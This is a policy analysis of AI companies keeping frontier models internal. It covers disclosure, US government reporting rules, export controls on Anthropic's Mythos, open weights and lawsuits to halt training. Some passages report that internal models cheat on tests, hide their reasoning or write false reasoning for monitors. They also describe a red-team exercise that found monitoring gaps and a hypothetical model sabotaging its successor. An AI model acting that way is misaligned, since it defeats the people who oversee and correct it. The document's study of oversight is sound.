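A developer can mislead without publishing a false number. Suppose Larkfield's public model scores 94% on a programming test and its sealed model scores 97%. The sealed model might be slightly better, or it might be able to run a research project for a month, and a test on which both models score near the maximum can't show which. Larkfield could also understate the sealed model's abilities by giving it little time on each problem or by omitting the test on which it improved most. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the best models may be close to the maximum score on the two benchmarks they recommend, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro.

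They think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could embarrass them later. That seems too hopeful when the model is sealed, because outsiders lack the evidence they would need to contradict the record. Companies have also been lax about reporting on models that anyone could test. According to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1. A duty to publish can also discourage a company from looking for problems, because it would have to reveal what it found.

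Outside testing is the obvious remedy, and its largest trial so far took place in early 2026. Charnock and colleagues note that four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) let METR examine their best in-house models for a joint report on the risks of internal use. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a related exercise in which a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic, imagining that he was an evil copy of Claude and looking for ways to start a rogue AI operation. He found several weaknesses in monitoring and security that the company hadn't known about. Larkfield's own staff might have found such weaknesses too, but they would have been checking their own work.

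The joint report also showed how much a company can control even when it cooperates. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR researcher who ran the project says METR had to show in advance how each question was relevant to misalignment risk, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and companies could redact what they had shared. A friend of the researcher compared this to auditing a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

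For months, only a small group within METR could discuss everything it had learned. When the researcher later talked to more colleagues, they raised many new considerations. This is some of the best evidence for Kokotajlo's claim that more people would notice more, although it comes from an evaluator whose work would be easier with wider access. It also counts against relying on confidential reports, because the people best placed to interpret them would face the same limits on discussion.

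Kokotajlo's group went further in July 2026, when it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by forcing AI companies to be more transparent (Axios' *First look*, 2026). Almost anything a company's researchers could see, including training code and experiments, would be public, while the weights stayed locked. This would make selective reporting much harder. Planned Obsolescence welcomes the idea but grants that companies would lose enormously valuable trade secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Both would lose far less if companies published only what their models can do, but outsiders would then depend more on what companies choose to report.

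### The cost of regular testing

Charnock and colleagues would require a new report after any significant change in internal use, and at least every 90 days. Developers already run many of the tests when they release a model, so much of the extra work would come at the start, when they list every internal model, find out what each one does and agree on how to describe it. Charnock and colleagues expect later reports to take much less work, though they did not estimate the staff time or money involved. Reports could be short when little has changed.

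The tests are demanding. A model may have to work for hours on a realistic research problem, and a small fault in the setup can make it look much weaker than it is. Computing costs are probably modest compared with those of a frontier training run, but the people who can design and check these tests are also needed for the company's other safety work. Internal models also change continuously, so a report may describe a version that staff have already replaced. If every significant change required a new report, companies might rush the tests or define "significant" so narrowly that few changes counted. A short set of fixed tests every three months, with a fuller review after a large jump in ability, would limit the work, but someone would have to replace the tests as they became too easy.

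## The case for telling governments but not the public

Charnock and colleagues would share the most sensitive details about internal models with regulators in confidence. Some writers on national security would make confidential reporting the main form of disclosure. They think the state must know how capable the strongest models are, but adversaries must not find out and the public doesn't need to know.

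AI policy researchers Oscar Delaney and Ashwin Acharya gave much of the reasoning in an August 2025 article for AI Frontiers. A country that steals a public model is still a few months behind. To catch up, it has to steal a newly trained internal model, so the models outsiders know least about are the most valuable to steal. Delaney and Acharya doubt that companies will protect these models well enough on their own. SL5 protection costs more than any one company can easily afford, and some security work, such as fixing bugs in software the whole industry uses, helps competitors as much as the company that does it.

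Government agencies know more than any company about stopping foreign spies, but they can't help protect a model they haven't heard of. Delaney and Acharya therefore want the US government to make companies report their most capable internal systems and how they use and guard them. They also want federal testers to examine models earlier in development. They compare these proposals with the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, which apply whether or not the laboratory sells anything.

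In July 2026 the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, argued in *Under the Radar* that a powerful new model is a national security event from the moment a company develops it. If a foreign power stole an internal model that American officials had never seen, it would have better hacking tools than the people defending American networks.

Delaney and Acharya's remedies rely mostly on the state, though they don't argue for keeping the public ignorant, and they complain that outside auditors can't see the dangers either. There are reasons to tell only governments. Officials can patch government networks, or warn hospitals and banks, before attackers have a similar model. A confidential report also doesn't show rivals what is achievable, so a rival that thought Larkfield's breakthrough was out of reach would probably not start looking for it.

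### What the government did in June 2026

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on AI and cybersecurity. It gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to design, among other things, a classified set of tests for hacking ability. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models qualify.

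The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier version allowed 90 days for the review, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). This part of the order does not authorise a compulsory licence for developing or releasing a model.

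Ten days later, on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a much stronger power against a single company. He sent Anthropic a letter telling it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The requirement covered the company's own foreign employees, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). American export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Lutnick gave no reason in the letter, but the America First Policy Institute cites reports that he acted after learning that users could get round the models' safeguards.

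Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. In a June 26 letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick let a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 without a licence. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, as Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then, according to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks and to cooperate with the government.

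### A successor known only to staff

The America First Policy Institute pointed out that both measures could miss the next model, a gap it calls the undisclosed-models loophole. The institute estimates that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026, so there is nearly always a next model.

The order's 30 days count back from a planned release. Suppose Larkfield keeps quiet about the model it finished in January and plans to offer it to a few partners in October. Officials would first see the model in September, after Larkfield's staff had used it for eight months and perhaps built a better one. If Larkfield never plans a release, the 30 days never begin. The clause about models "under development" might fill the gap, but it only lets a developer ask whether a model is covered. The America First Policy Institute notes that it isn't clear whether asking means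 giving officials access, or at what stage.

The tests also cover only hacking. A model that could run Larkfield's AI research by itself but was mediocre at hacking wouldn't qualify, though officials might need to know about it more than about any other.

The export controls covered use inside the company, but they applied to only two models, by name. If Anthropic had trained a "Mythos 5.5", the institute's hypothetical example, its foreign employees could have used it freely while the letter barred them from the weaker Mythos 5. The institute cites reports that a real successor finished training in late June and faced no controls. The Commerce Department was willing to restrict a model's use inside a company, but it could name only the models it knew about. Watching for new products would also miss developers that don't release any. When the institute wrote, Safe Superintelligence had never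 released a product, and the institute believed the government had no view of the company's work at all.

### Three ways to close the gap

The institute's mildest option keeps the framework voluntary but reads the clause about models under development more broadly. Once a model matched or beat the best one the company already had, officials could request access to decide whether the framework covered it. This needs no new law, but companies could still refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. It also suggests that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic affects companies' compliance. Because Anthropic had to withdraw two models, other companies may be less willing to disclose internal ones.

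A stricter option would have the president require top companies to submit such models to the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies. Officials would both test the models and use them, for example to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure before anyone else had an equally strong model. The institute doesn't name a law that would let the president require this, and a voluntary framework doesn't provide that authority. If officials took a copy of the weights, there would also be another place to steal them from. Testing the model inside the company's own enclave avoids that risk, but is less useful to an agency that wants to run the model on its own secret networks.

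Companies could instead send governments reports, which the institute suggests should be monthly and could be voluntary or compulsory. They would cover internal models' test scores, the computing power they use, and weaknesses in the models and the systems that run them. Reporting would burden companies less than giving access, but officials would have to take the company's word for what the reports contain. A reasonable compromise would be to require reports from every large developer and test a model when its scores jump.

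The trigger for reporting matters as much as the choice of option. The institute wants a company to report any system, at any stage of development, that matches or beats the company's own best score on the classified tests. This rule is harder to avoid than one tied to release, which a company can evade by calling a model experimental or altering it slightly. A stronger successor would trigger reporting whatever its name and whether or not anyone plans to sell it.

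The trigger would also go off very often, because developers save copies of a model throughout training. If Larkfield's best model scores 60, and weekly copies of the new one score 52, 58, 61, 64 and 67, the last three all qualify. So does any version of the finished model that Larkfield trains further for a particular job, if it scores at least as well. Officials would soon have more near-identical models than they could examine. Instead, they could ask for one report when a model first passes the old best, and another only after the score rises by a further ten points, say.

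The rule also depends on someone running the tests, which are classified. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A company that can't run the tests won't know when its model has reached the threshold, and one that can might choose to test rarely. A fixed testing schedule during training would help with both problems. The rule also needs a minimum level of ability, because otherwise it would cover even a small company's best model, however weak. The institute's compulsory option limits the duty to models that meet the order's threshold or probably would if tested.

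### What has changed since July

The government finished its framework at the start of August 2026 but decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Officials may have adopted the institute's broader reading of the order, but outsiders can't check. The text was still unpublished on October 13, and one of the unknowns Conner listed in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was which models it covers. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under freedom of information law and sued to get it. The AI critic Gary Marcus showed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the 132 pages the government produced revealed very little.

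Some officials want to see more. In *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), DiMolfetta reported that the agency had a large role in the testing programme. But the programme was still voluntary, and the agency's deputy director didn't say which companies had joined.

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on frontier models, which is also voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities during training, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor to check them again, and report to an independent committee of the board. The monitoring starts during training, while the order's review begins at most 30 days before a planned release. But companies report the results to their own directors,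 and none of the terms Mascellino describes requires anyone to tell the government that a new model exists.

In October a White House task force began work on a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and similar problems to the government, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Officials would learn about break-ins and misbehaving models, but not necessarily about a much stronger model that had caused no trouble. On the public evidence, that loophole is still open. The task force discussed no new rules at its first meeting, and it has until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology.

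### Officials who keep the secret too

Telling the government may only add a few people to the group of insiders. The secret project Kokotajlo imagined included some White House officials, and he still expected it to go badly. An administration that wants to beat China and fears a public outcry has much the same reasons to stay silent as the company does. It may also want the model for itself. Three days after signing the order, Trump directed national security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

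Secret rules also give a president great power over companies. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration now effectively licenses frontier models, with no published standards and no explicit authority from Congress. It imagines a president secretly giving one political party early access to a model before an election, or holding back one company's model while approving a competitor's. It offers no evidence that either has happened. But OpenAI agreed to limit its GPT-5.6 preview two weeks after the government forced Anthropic's models offline, and a company in that position would understandably find a voluntary request hard to refuse. The centre accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, but it wants disclosure of such decisions to be mandatory and companies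 to be able to challenge them in court.

One reply is to inform several agencies, so that no single office can bury a warning. The Treasury would focus first on banks and the NSA on espionage, so each might notice something the other missed. But all of them answer to the same president, and one department can act without the rest. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the action against Anthropic had gone through no interagency review and didn't need one (S&P Global, 2026).

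Legislative committees are a better check because they include the president's opponents. Congress already oversees spy agencies partly through committees that receive classified briefings. Committees can question officials behind closed doors and withhold money, but they need to receive the information automatically. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) shows that a House member was still asking basic questions about the controls on Anthropic in June 2026, six days after Lutnick imposed them. Members can't tell voters what they learn in a classified briefing, so a committee can restrain the executive without making the public better informed.

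### Whether officials would understand what they learn

Reporting to the government does little good if officials can't judge the reports. The Congressional Research Service found that the order left unclear who would do technical work such as designing the tests, and with what resources. But the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had experienced testers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. So the government could already test withheld models when companies cooperated.

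In June, however, Gizmodo reported on a White House directive that curbed the unit, and the order left it to the NSA's director to decide which models are covered. The NSA has extensive expertise in hacking, so it is a sensible choice for the current tests, but working out whether a model might sabotage its successors takes different skills. The government could hire people with those skills or give security clearances to outside evaluators. Either would help more than sending more reports to existing agencies.

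### How much each new recipient adds to the risk of a leak

Everyone who learns about a model might leak it, even by accident, as when a government staffer leaked access to xAI's internal models. Telling officials adds less risk when many people already know. Suppose each person who knows independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking in a given year. If 1,000 employees know, the chance of at least one leak is already 63%, and telling 50 officials raises it to 65%. If only 50 employees know, the chance is about 5%, and telling 50 officials nearly doubles it.

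The objection is therefore weak for companies where, as the America First Policy Institute believes, thousands of people hear about a new model before the government does. It is much stronger for the kind of project Kokotajlo fears, which only a few dozen insiders know about, but that is also the kind a government most needs to hear about. The harm from a leak also depends on what officials receive, because a leaked test score might encourage rivals, while leaked weights would give them the model. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding many sensitive model details could attract attackers, which is a reason to give each agency only what it needs and to leave the weights with the company.

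Delaney and Acharya suggest that security clearances might be appropriate for key company staff. Background checks and the threat of prosecution would probably make leaks rarer. But American clearances normally require citizenship, and the America First Policy Institute says over half of researchers at the top companies are foreign nationals. The institute treats this as a security threat, though nationality is weak evidence of whether a particular researcher would help a foreign government. A broad clearance rule would keep many of the people who build the models, including people working on safety, from working with the strongest ones. The rule would also make it riskier for the remaining staff to warn outsiders if the company and the White House agreed to ignore a problem.

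## The case against having a withheld frontier at all

Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and the America First Policy Institute accept that a company may withhold its best model, but they disagree about who should know what it can do. Two other groups object to having a withheld model at all. Advocates of open models want the strongest systems in wide use, ideally with weights that anyone can download. The other group wants companies to stop training such systems, because the harm can start before a model is ready to release.

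### Renting from a handful of companies

Ben Brooks, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center who used to lead public policy at the AI company Stability AI, warned of "digital feudalism" in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He feared an economy in which everyone has to automate their work with tools that a few companies own and can change at will. He thought American developers were settling on an unspoken rule of publishing the weights of weaker models and charging for access to the best ones. OpenAI, for example, published the weights of GPT-OSS two days before it released the stronger GPT-5, whose weights it kept.

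Anyone with a model's weights can do things that a paying customer can't. An auditor can search the model for hidden faults, and a hospital can retrain it for its own patients. A small business can run it on its own machines, so it needn't rely on a supplier's promise to keep its data private. Developers make wide use of this access, and by August 2025 they had shared about 160,000 modified versions of Qwen, the open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Scientists lose out too when the best models are closed. Konwinski (2026) complains in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the universities behind many of AI's breakthroughs can barely use the systems built on them.

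Brooks also puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a model. He would allow powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures couldn't reduce. A model is only one of the things a criminal needs. Banks can block payments, suppliers can control dangerous chemicals, and software makers can fix flaws. Brooks accepts that governments might require outside tests before a release, so a specific, well-supported finding could change his mind about a particular model. He objects to restrictions based on speculation, especially when they benefit companies that sell closed models.

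### The argument after Mythos

Brooks's claim that the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage became much harder to defend in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model only to a small group of organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first.

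Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos's abilities. The security company AISLE tested eight smaller models on the flaws that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reported that all eight detected the main flaw, including a model that cost 11 cents per million tokens. If such cheap models could replace Mythos, withholding it would deprive defenders of a tool that attackers more or less already had. But *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that AISLE had given the models a lot of help, including telling them which code to look at and what sort of flaw to look for. Finding a flaw without those hints is much harder.

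According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, an audit by Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could discover flaws and build working attacks on its own. The audit weakens the complaint that outsiders can't check a developer's claims about risk, since a government institute checked these claims without a public release. The complaint still holds for models that no outsider has tested.

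The researcher Nathan Lambert made a better argument for openness in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He doesn't deny the danger, but he thinks the world can't keep relying on one private company to determine the security of essential infrastructure, and that strong open models would help outsiders judge how dangerous the closed ones are. He also guesses that running a model the size of Mythos takes about 100 high-end chips and $10,000 a day. On those figures, publishing the weights would help the most capable attackers but not amateurs with only a laptop.

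The same costs limit what openness can do for everyone else. A bill of $10,000 a day is about $3.7 million a year, more than most university departments and small companies can afford. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a Fortune article (2026) that open models only partly relieve the concentration of power because they still take computing power to run. The best answer to this objection is that many hosting companies could rent out the same open model, so a customer could leave one that raised its prices. Power would then move from the developer to the owners of chips, who are more numerous but still few.

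Lambert doesn't ask for immediate release either. He concedes that hacking may be the ability that makes publishing weights "morally grey", and he welcomes the delay of 6 to 18 months before open models catch up with closed ones. In effect, he accepts a withheld frontier as long as each model's head start is temporary. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) comes close to this position. It says that restricting Mythos at first may have been right, but predicts an equally capable open model within a year and argues that governments should use that time to get flaws fixed faster. The Trump administration instead proposed cutting $700 million from the civilian cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget.

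Open models were catching up in general ability by July, when the Chinese model Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Its debut prompted an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 organisations had signed by early August. The signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, which can go wrong in ways outsiders can't detect.

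Google and OpenAI both signed the letter, although they sell access to closed models. Signing was easy for them because the signatories ask the government not to restrict open models but don't ask any company to publish its best model. Support for open weights is therefore much broader than support for ending the withheld frontier.

Amodei didn't sign, and in a reply published by Anthropic he agreed that open weights increase competition and give customers more control, but doubted that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. His main worry is biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years to roll out. If he is right, the case for wide release is stronger for a model good at finding software flaws than for one good at virology, and a single general-purpose model may be good at both.

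The Next Web quotes critics who attribute Anthropic's reluctance to its business interests. Anthropic does profit from closed models, but NVIDIA, which signed the letter, sells chips to people who run open ones. Neither company's interest is much evidence of whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

### A release that nobody can undo

Brooks and Amodei agree that a developer can't take back published weights, any more than it could recall stolen ones. If researchers discover a dangerous ability six months after release, the developer can do little more than warn people.

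A developer that sells access to a model can later withdraw that access, as Anthropic did in June when it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This doesn't undo what people have already done with the model's answers, but it stops them from getting more.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng saw the same episode as an argument for open models. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (Ng, 2026), he wrote that many governments, including American allies, had now seen how suddenly the United States could cut off their access to AI. He also objected that Anthropic had at first secretly weakened Fable's answers to people it detected doing language-model research. Anthropic made the restriction visible after a backlash. Somebody running a downloaded model wouldn't have to worry about losing access or about secret restrictions like this one. Customers of a service can't have that independence if its owner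 can shut it down in an emergency, because the owner could also shut it down for a bad reason.

It therefore makes sense to offer a model as a service first and decide about the weights later, because a developer that waits can still publish them but can't take them back once it has. This doesn't settle how long the delay should last, and a company with a profitable closed model could always ask for one more test. Stalling would be harder if the company had a fixed date for publishing the weights, which only a specific finding by outside testers could postpone. This arrangement would also require the company to serve the model to the public in the meantime, which the draft SL5 standard rules out for anything on its protected network.

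### Harm before release

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, METR argued that powerful AI can cause harm before it is released. This is the main premise of the case against training. Thieves may steal the model, employees may misuse it, and the model itself may pursue goals its makers didn't intend, perhaps even during training. This makes AI different from cars, for which crash tests before sale work well because a car that nobody drives doesn't hurt anyone.

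METR also considers training a model harder to reverse than selling access to it. A company can shut down a service, but as long as the weights exist, someone could steal them. Even if the company deleted them, it might never be sure that nobody had made a copy.

An SL5 enclave protects well against theft but much less well against the other two dangers. Its narrow channel makes the weights very slow to copy, but it still lets out the model's answers, and people act on them. If a misaligned model hid a flaw in its successor's code, the flaw would leave the enclave as part of the model's ordinary output.

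METR wanted companies to test models earlier, forecast what the next one would be able to do, and avoid developing models that their safeguards couldn't handle, but it didn't conclude that they should stop development. Stix and colleagues similarly recommend that companies test a model for scheming, or secretly working against its makers, before staff use it. These recommendations would require companies to stop only if their safeguards couldn't handle the next model.

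### Employees who doubt their own safeguards

Some people at the leading companies think they have reached that point. Mills reports in the Axios article of November 24, 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Training by trial and error rewards a model for passing tests, so a capable model may learn to cheat. The most advanced models have also hidden their reasoning, or written a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Unreleased models had already caused harm outside the companies, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

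Some sources say researchers can solve the problem, while others call for companies to stop training new models. A third idea is to keep future frontier models for internal use and let outsiders benefit through products in areas such as science and mathematics.

Restricting a model to internal use would help if the main danger came from customers. It would help much less if the model deceived its own monitors, because it would still be working inside the company, possibly on its successors. Anthropic's spokesperson accepted this, telling Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility begins in training, that it might slow down even at a cost, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, but slower releases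 do little to reassure people worried about what happens before release.

The news story has more than two dozen sources, which is a lot, and they include people with direct knowledge of models that outsiders can't examine. But the sources are anonymous, and the story contains no test results. "Difficult to control" could describe a model that cheats on programming tests or one that actively resists its operators, and the second would make a far stronger case for stopping. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article that raises alarm about internal use, also notes METR's judgement that current agents could not directly take over.

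### Asking a court to stop it

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They are suing under California's unfair competition law and claim that the threat from these models has forced them to divert resources from other work.

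Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful. Three involve deploying AI systems, such as ones that can escape their developers' control. The other two are letting AI systems improve themselves and developing AGI or superintelligence, and a company could do both without releasing a model. The suit therefore covers the withheld frontier in a way that ordinary product safety rules do not.

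Much of the evidence comes from the defendants. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These statements make it hard for the companies to call the danger imaginary. But Amodei's estimate is about AI as a whole, so a judge can't infer from it how much the risk would fall if five companies stopped and the others carried on.

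No court had ruled on the claims when Bot Mutiny reported on them the next day. Even an unsuccessful suit could reveal new information, since plaintiffs in American civil cases can demand internal documents if the case gets far enough. The companies would probably ask the judge to seal the most sensitive ones.

### Who would have to stop

An order against these defendants wouldn't bind Safe Superintelligence, which isn't among them, or the Chinese developer of Kimi K3. The worst case for a partial halt may be the one Amodei describes in his reply on open weights, in which an authoritarian government secretly trains a powerful model and gives it only to its army and security services. A halt that leaves out such rivals could let them take the lead.

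Companies could try to arrange a wider halt among themselves, but that may be illegal. In September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company after the companies' leaders publicly supported slowing down. The subscribers don't object to each company slowing down by itself, but they argue that antitrust law forbids rivals from agreeing to do it together (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). A law requiring a halt would avoid this problem within one country, but extending the halt to other countries would require a treaty.

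One company acting alone can lawfully pause training. OpenAI said in September that it had paused training its most capable models (Downing, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*). A rival deciding whether to follow would want to know which training runs had stopped, whether staff were still improving existing models, and how strong those models were.

The last question could wreck an agreement even if everyone meant to keep it. Suppose Larkfield's public model scores 60 on some test, its undisclosed model scores 80, and its rivals' best models score 65. If they all agree to train nothing new, the rivals will think Larkfield is slightly behind, but they will have made its 15-point lead permanent, and Larkfield can keep using the stronger model. If the rivals suspect a hidden lead beforehand, they will refuse to sign until someone has inspected Larkfield's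 undisclosed models. Larkfield then has a reason to finish one more model before the inspectors arrive.

Inspectors would also have to distinguish forbidden training runs from permitted work on the same chips, and decide how much further training turns an old model into a new one. They would need access in every country with a serious developer. Amodei wants worldwide safety tests rather than a halt, and says even the tests would need the Chinese Communist Party's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible on preventing biological weapons, because China has as much to fear from them as anyone.

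## How far unreleased models have run ahead of public ones

Rivals negotiating a pause would need to know how strong each other's unreleased models were, and the other proposals also depend on the usual size of these hidden leads. Past models give some idea, but the estimate varies with the dates one compares. A model first goes through *pretraining*, the long phase in which it learns to predict text. The company then trains it for particular skills, lets staff use it, announces it and perhaps releases it. The lag from the end of pretraining to release is much longer than the lag from first staff use to announcement.

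### The record since GPT-4

Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, reports the two longest delays on record in *How useful is the information you get* (2026). He writes that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. The America First Policy Institute reports that OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. The last two rows of the table are based on statements Anthropic and Google DeepMind made when they published their models' results.

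| Model | Inside the company | What outsiders learned first | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Pretraining ended about seven months before release | Its abilities, in early 2023 | Early 2023 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | A forerunner, Q*, existed by November 2023 | Its abilities, in September 2024 | September 2024 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Start unknown | Its abilities, in December 2024 | April 2025 |
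| Olympiad model (OpenAI) | Start unknown | Its gold-medal score, in summer 2025 | Still months away when OpenAI announced the score |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | In use at least six weeks before the announcement | Its existence, from a leak in March 2026; its test results in April | Selected organisations only |
| Unnamed Claude model (Anthropic) | Working by October 16, 2026 | A result in computer science, later that month | None at the time |
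| A version of Gemini 4 (Google DeepMind) | Start unknown | A proof in number theory, on December 2, 2026 | None at the time |

The ten-month estimate for o1 is probably too high. Shlegeris counts from the first sign of Q*, and an early research system may have been much weaker than the model OpenAI eventually released.

OpenAI revealed what GPT-4 and o1 could do at about the time it released them. From o3 onwards, developers more often announced a result first and offered the model later, or not at all. Developers therefore seem to disclose new capabilities sooner than they used to, but it isn't clear that the public gets access any sooner. Competition may explain both, because an early announcement impresses investors and potential recruits without giving rivals any outputs to train their own models on.

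The public first heard of Claude Mythos when Anthropic accidentally left unpublished material on its website without a password, according to Gizmodo's *Leaked Anthropic Model Presents ‘Unprecedented Cybersecurity Risks,’ Much to Pentagon’s Pleasure*. In a draft blog post among that material, Anthropic described Mythos as by far its most powerful model, at a time when its best public model was Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then confirmed that Mythos existed and called it a step change. The leaked material also suggested that Mythos was very expensive to run, so its hacking ability may not have been the only reason to hold it back.

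The dates are uncertain even for Mythos, one of the best-documented cases. Shlegeris says Anthropic published test results one month after staff began using the model, while Maheshwari and colleagues put the announcement at least two weeks later. For the olympiad model and o3, outsiders don't know how long the developer had the model before mentioning it publicly.

The table leaves out every model that a company built and used but never mentioned, so the longest lags may be missing. It also leaves out dozens of routine releases, most of which probably had shorter lags than those listed.

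### Estimates of the usual lag

In an April 2025 essay published by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. The lag for GPT-4 falls within that range, and the lag for o1 falls just outside it. Kokotajlo had kept the essay in draft for about a year, so the guess may partly describe 2024, when o1 was still secret.

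Shlegeris's figure of 2.5 months is his estimate of how far ahead he would have to see public news and industry gossip to learn as much that is useful for safety as he would by joining a frontier company. It covers everything an employee might learn, not just how capable unreleased models are. Shlegeris considers knowledge such as how the company trains its models to behave and which managers can be trusted under pressure more important than early news about what models can do. He thinks insiders now learn about capabilities only slightly before everyone else, because competition pushes companies to release models quickly.

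Shlegeris talks to company researchers all the time and hears many rumours, so a legislator or a university scientist would probably gain much more from the same job than his estimate of 2.5 months. Company staff he asked gave similar answers, but he would like to see a proper survey.

The America First Policy Institute estimated that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in capability in early 2026. It attributes the gap to the weeks that engineers spend teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, making it cheaper to run and improving it at important tasks. The institute thinks the gap is probably widening, because companies now often add a stage before release in which only selected cybersecurity teams can use the new model.

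A newer estimate of the gap is much smaller, at roughly three weeks. It is based on a chart that METR published in November 2026, which includes scores for several of Anthropic's internal models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) noticed that two internal models had the same dates as public ones and scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. Anthropic's scores were rising by about 29 points a year, so that difference represents about three weeks of progress. dprkay infers that each pair is two versions of one underlying model. If so, the estimate measures how far a public version trails the internal version of the same model, and a completely new model could be much further ahead.

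These numbers could all be right. Suppose Larkfield publishes its January model's scores in March and releases the model in July. The disclosure lag is still two months, but the wait for access is six months. If Larkfield's best internal model in July is only slightly better than the released one, the capability gap that day may be only three weeks of progress. The gap will grow again as soon as the next model finishes training.

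Two months is a reasonable guess for the ordinary capability gap in early 2026, but it may be out of date. The unreleased models that Mills's sources described in late November sound more than two months ahead of the public ones, but outsiders can't measure the gap without test scores. For comparison, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026. If unreleased models were two months ahead of the public ones, the best open-weight models would trail them by about six months.

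### What a fixed lag is worth

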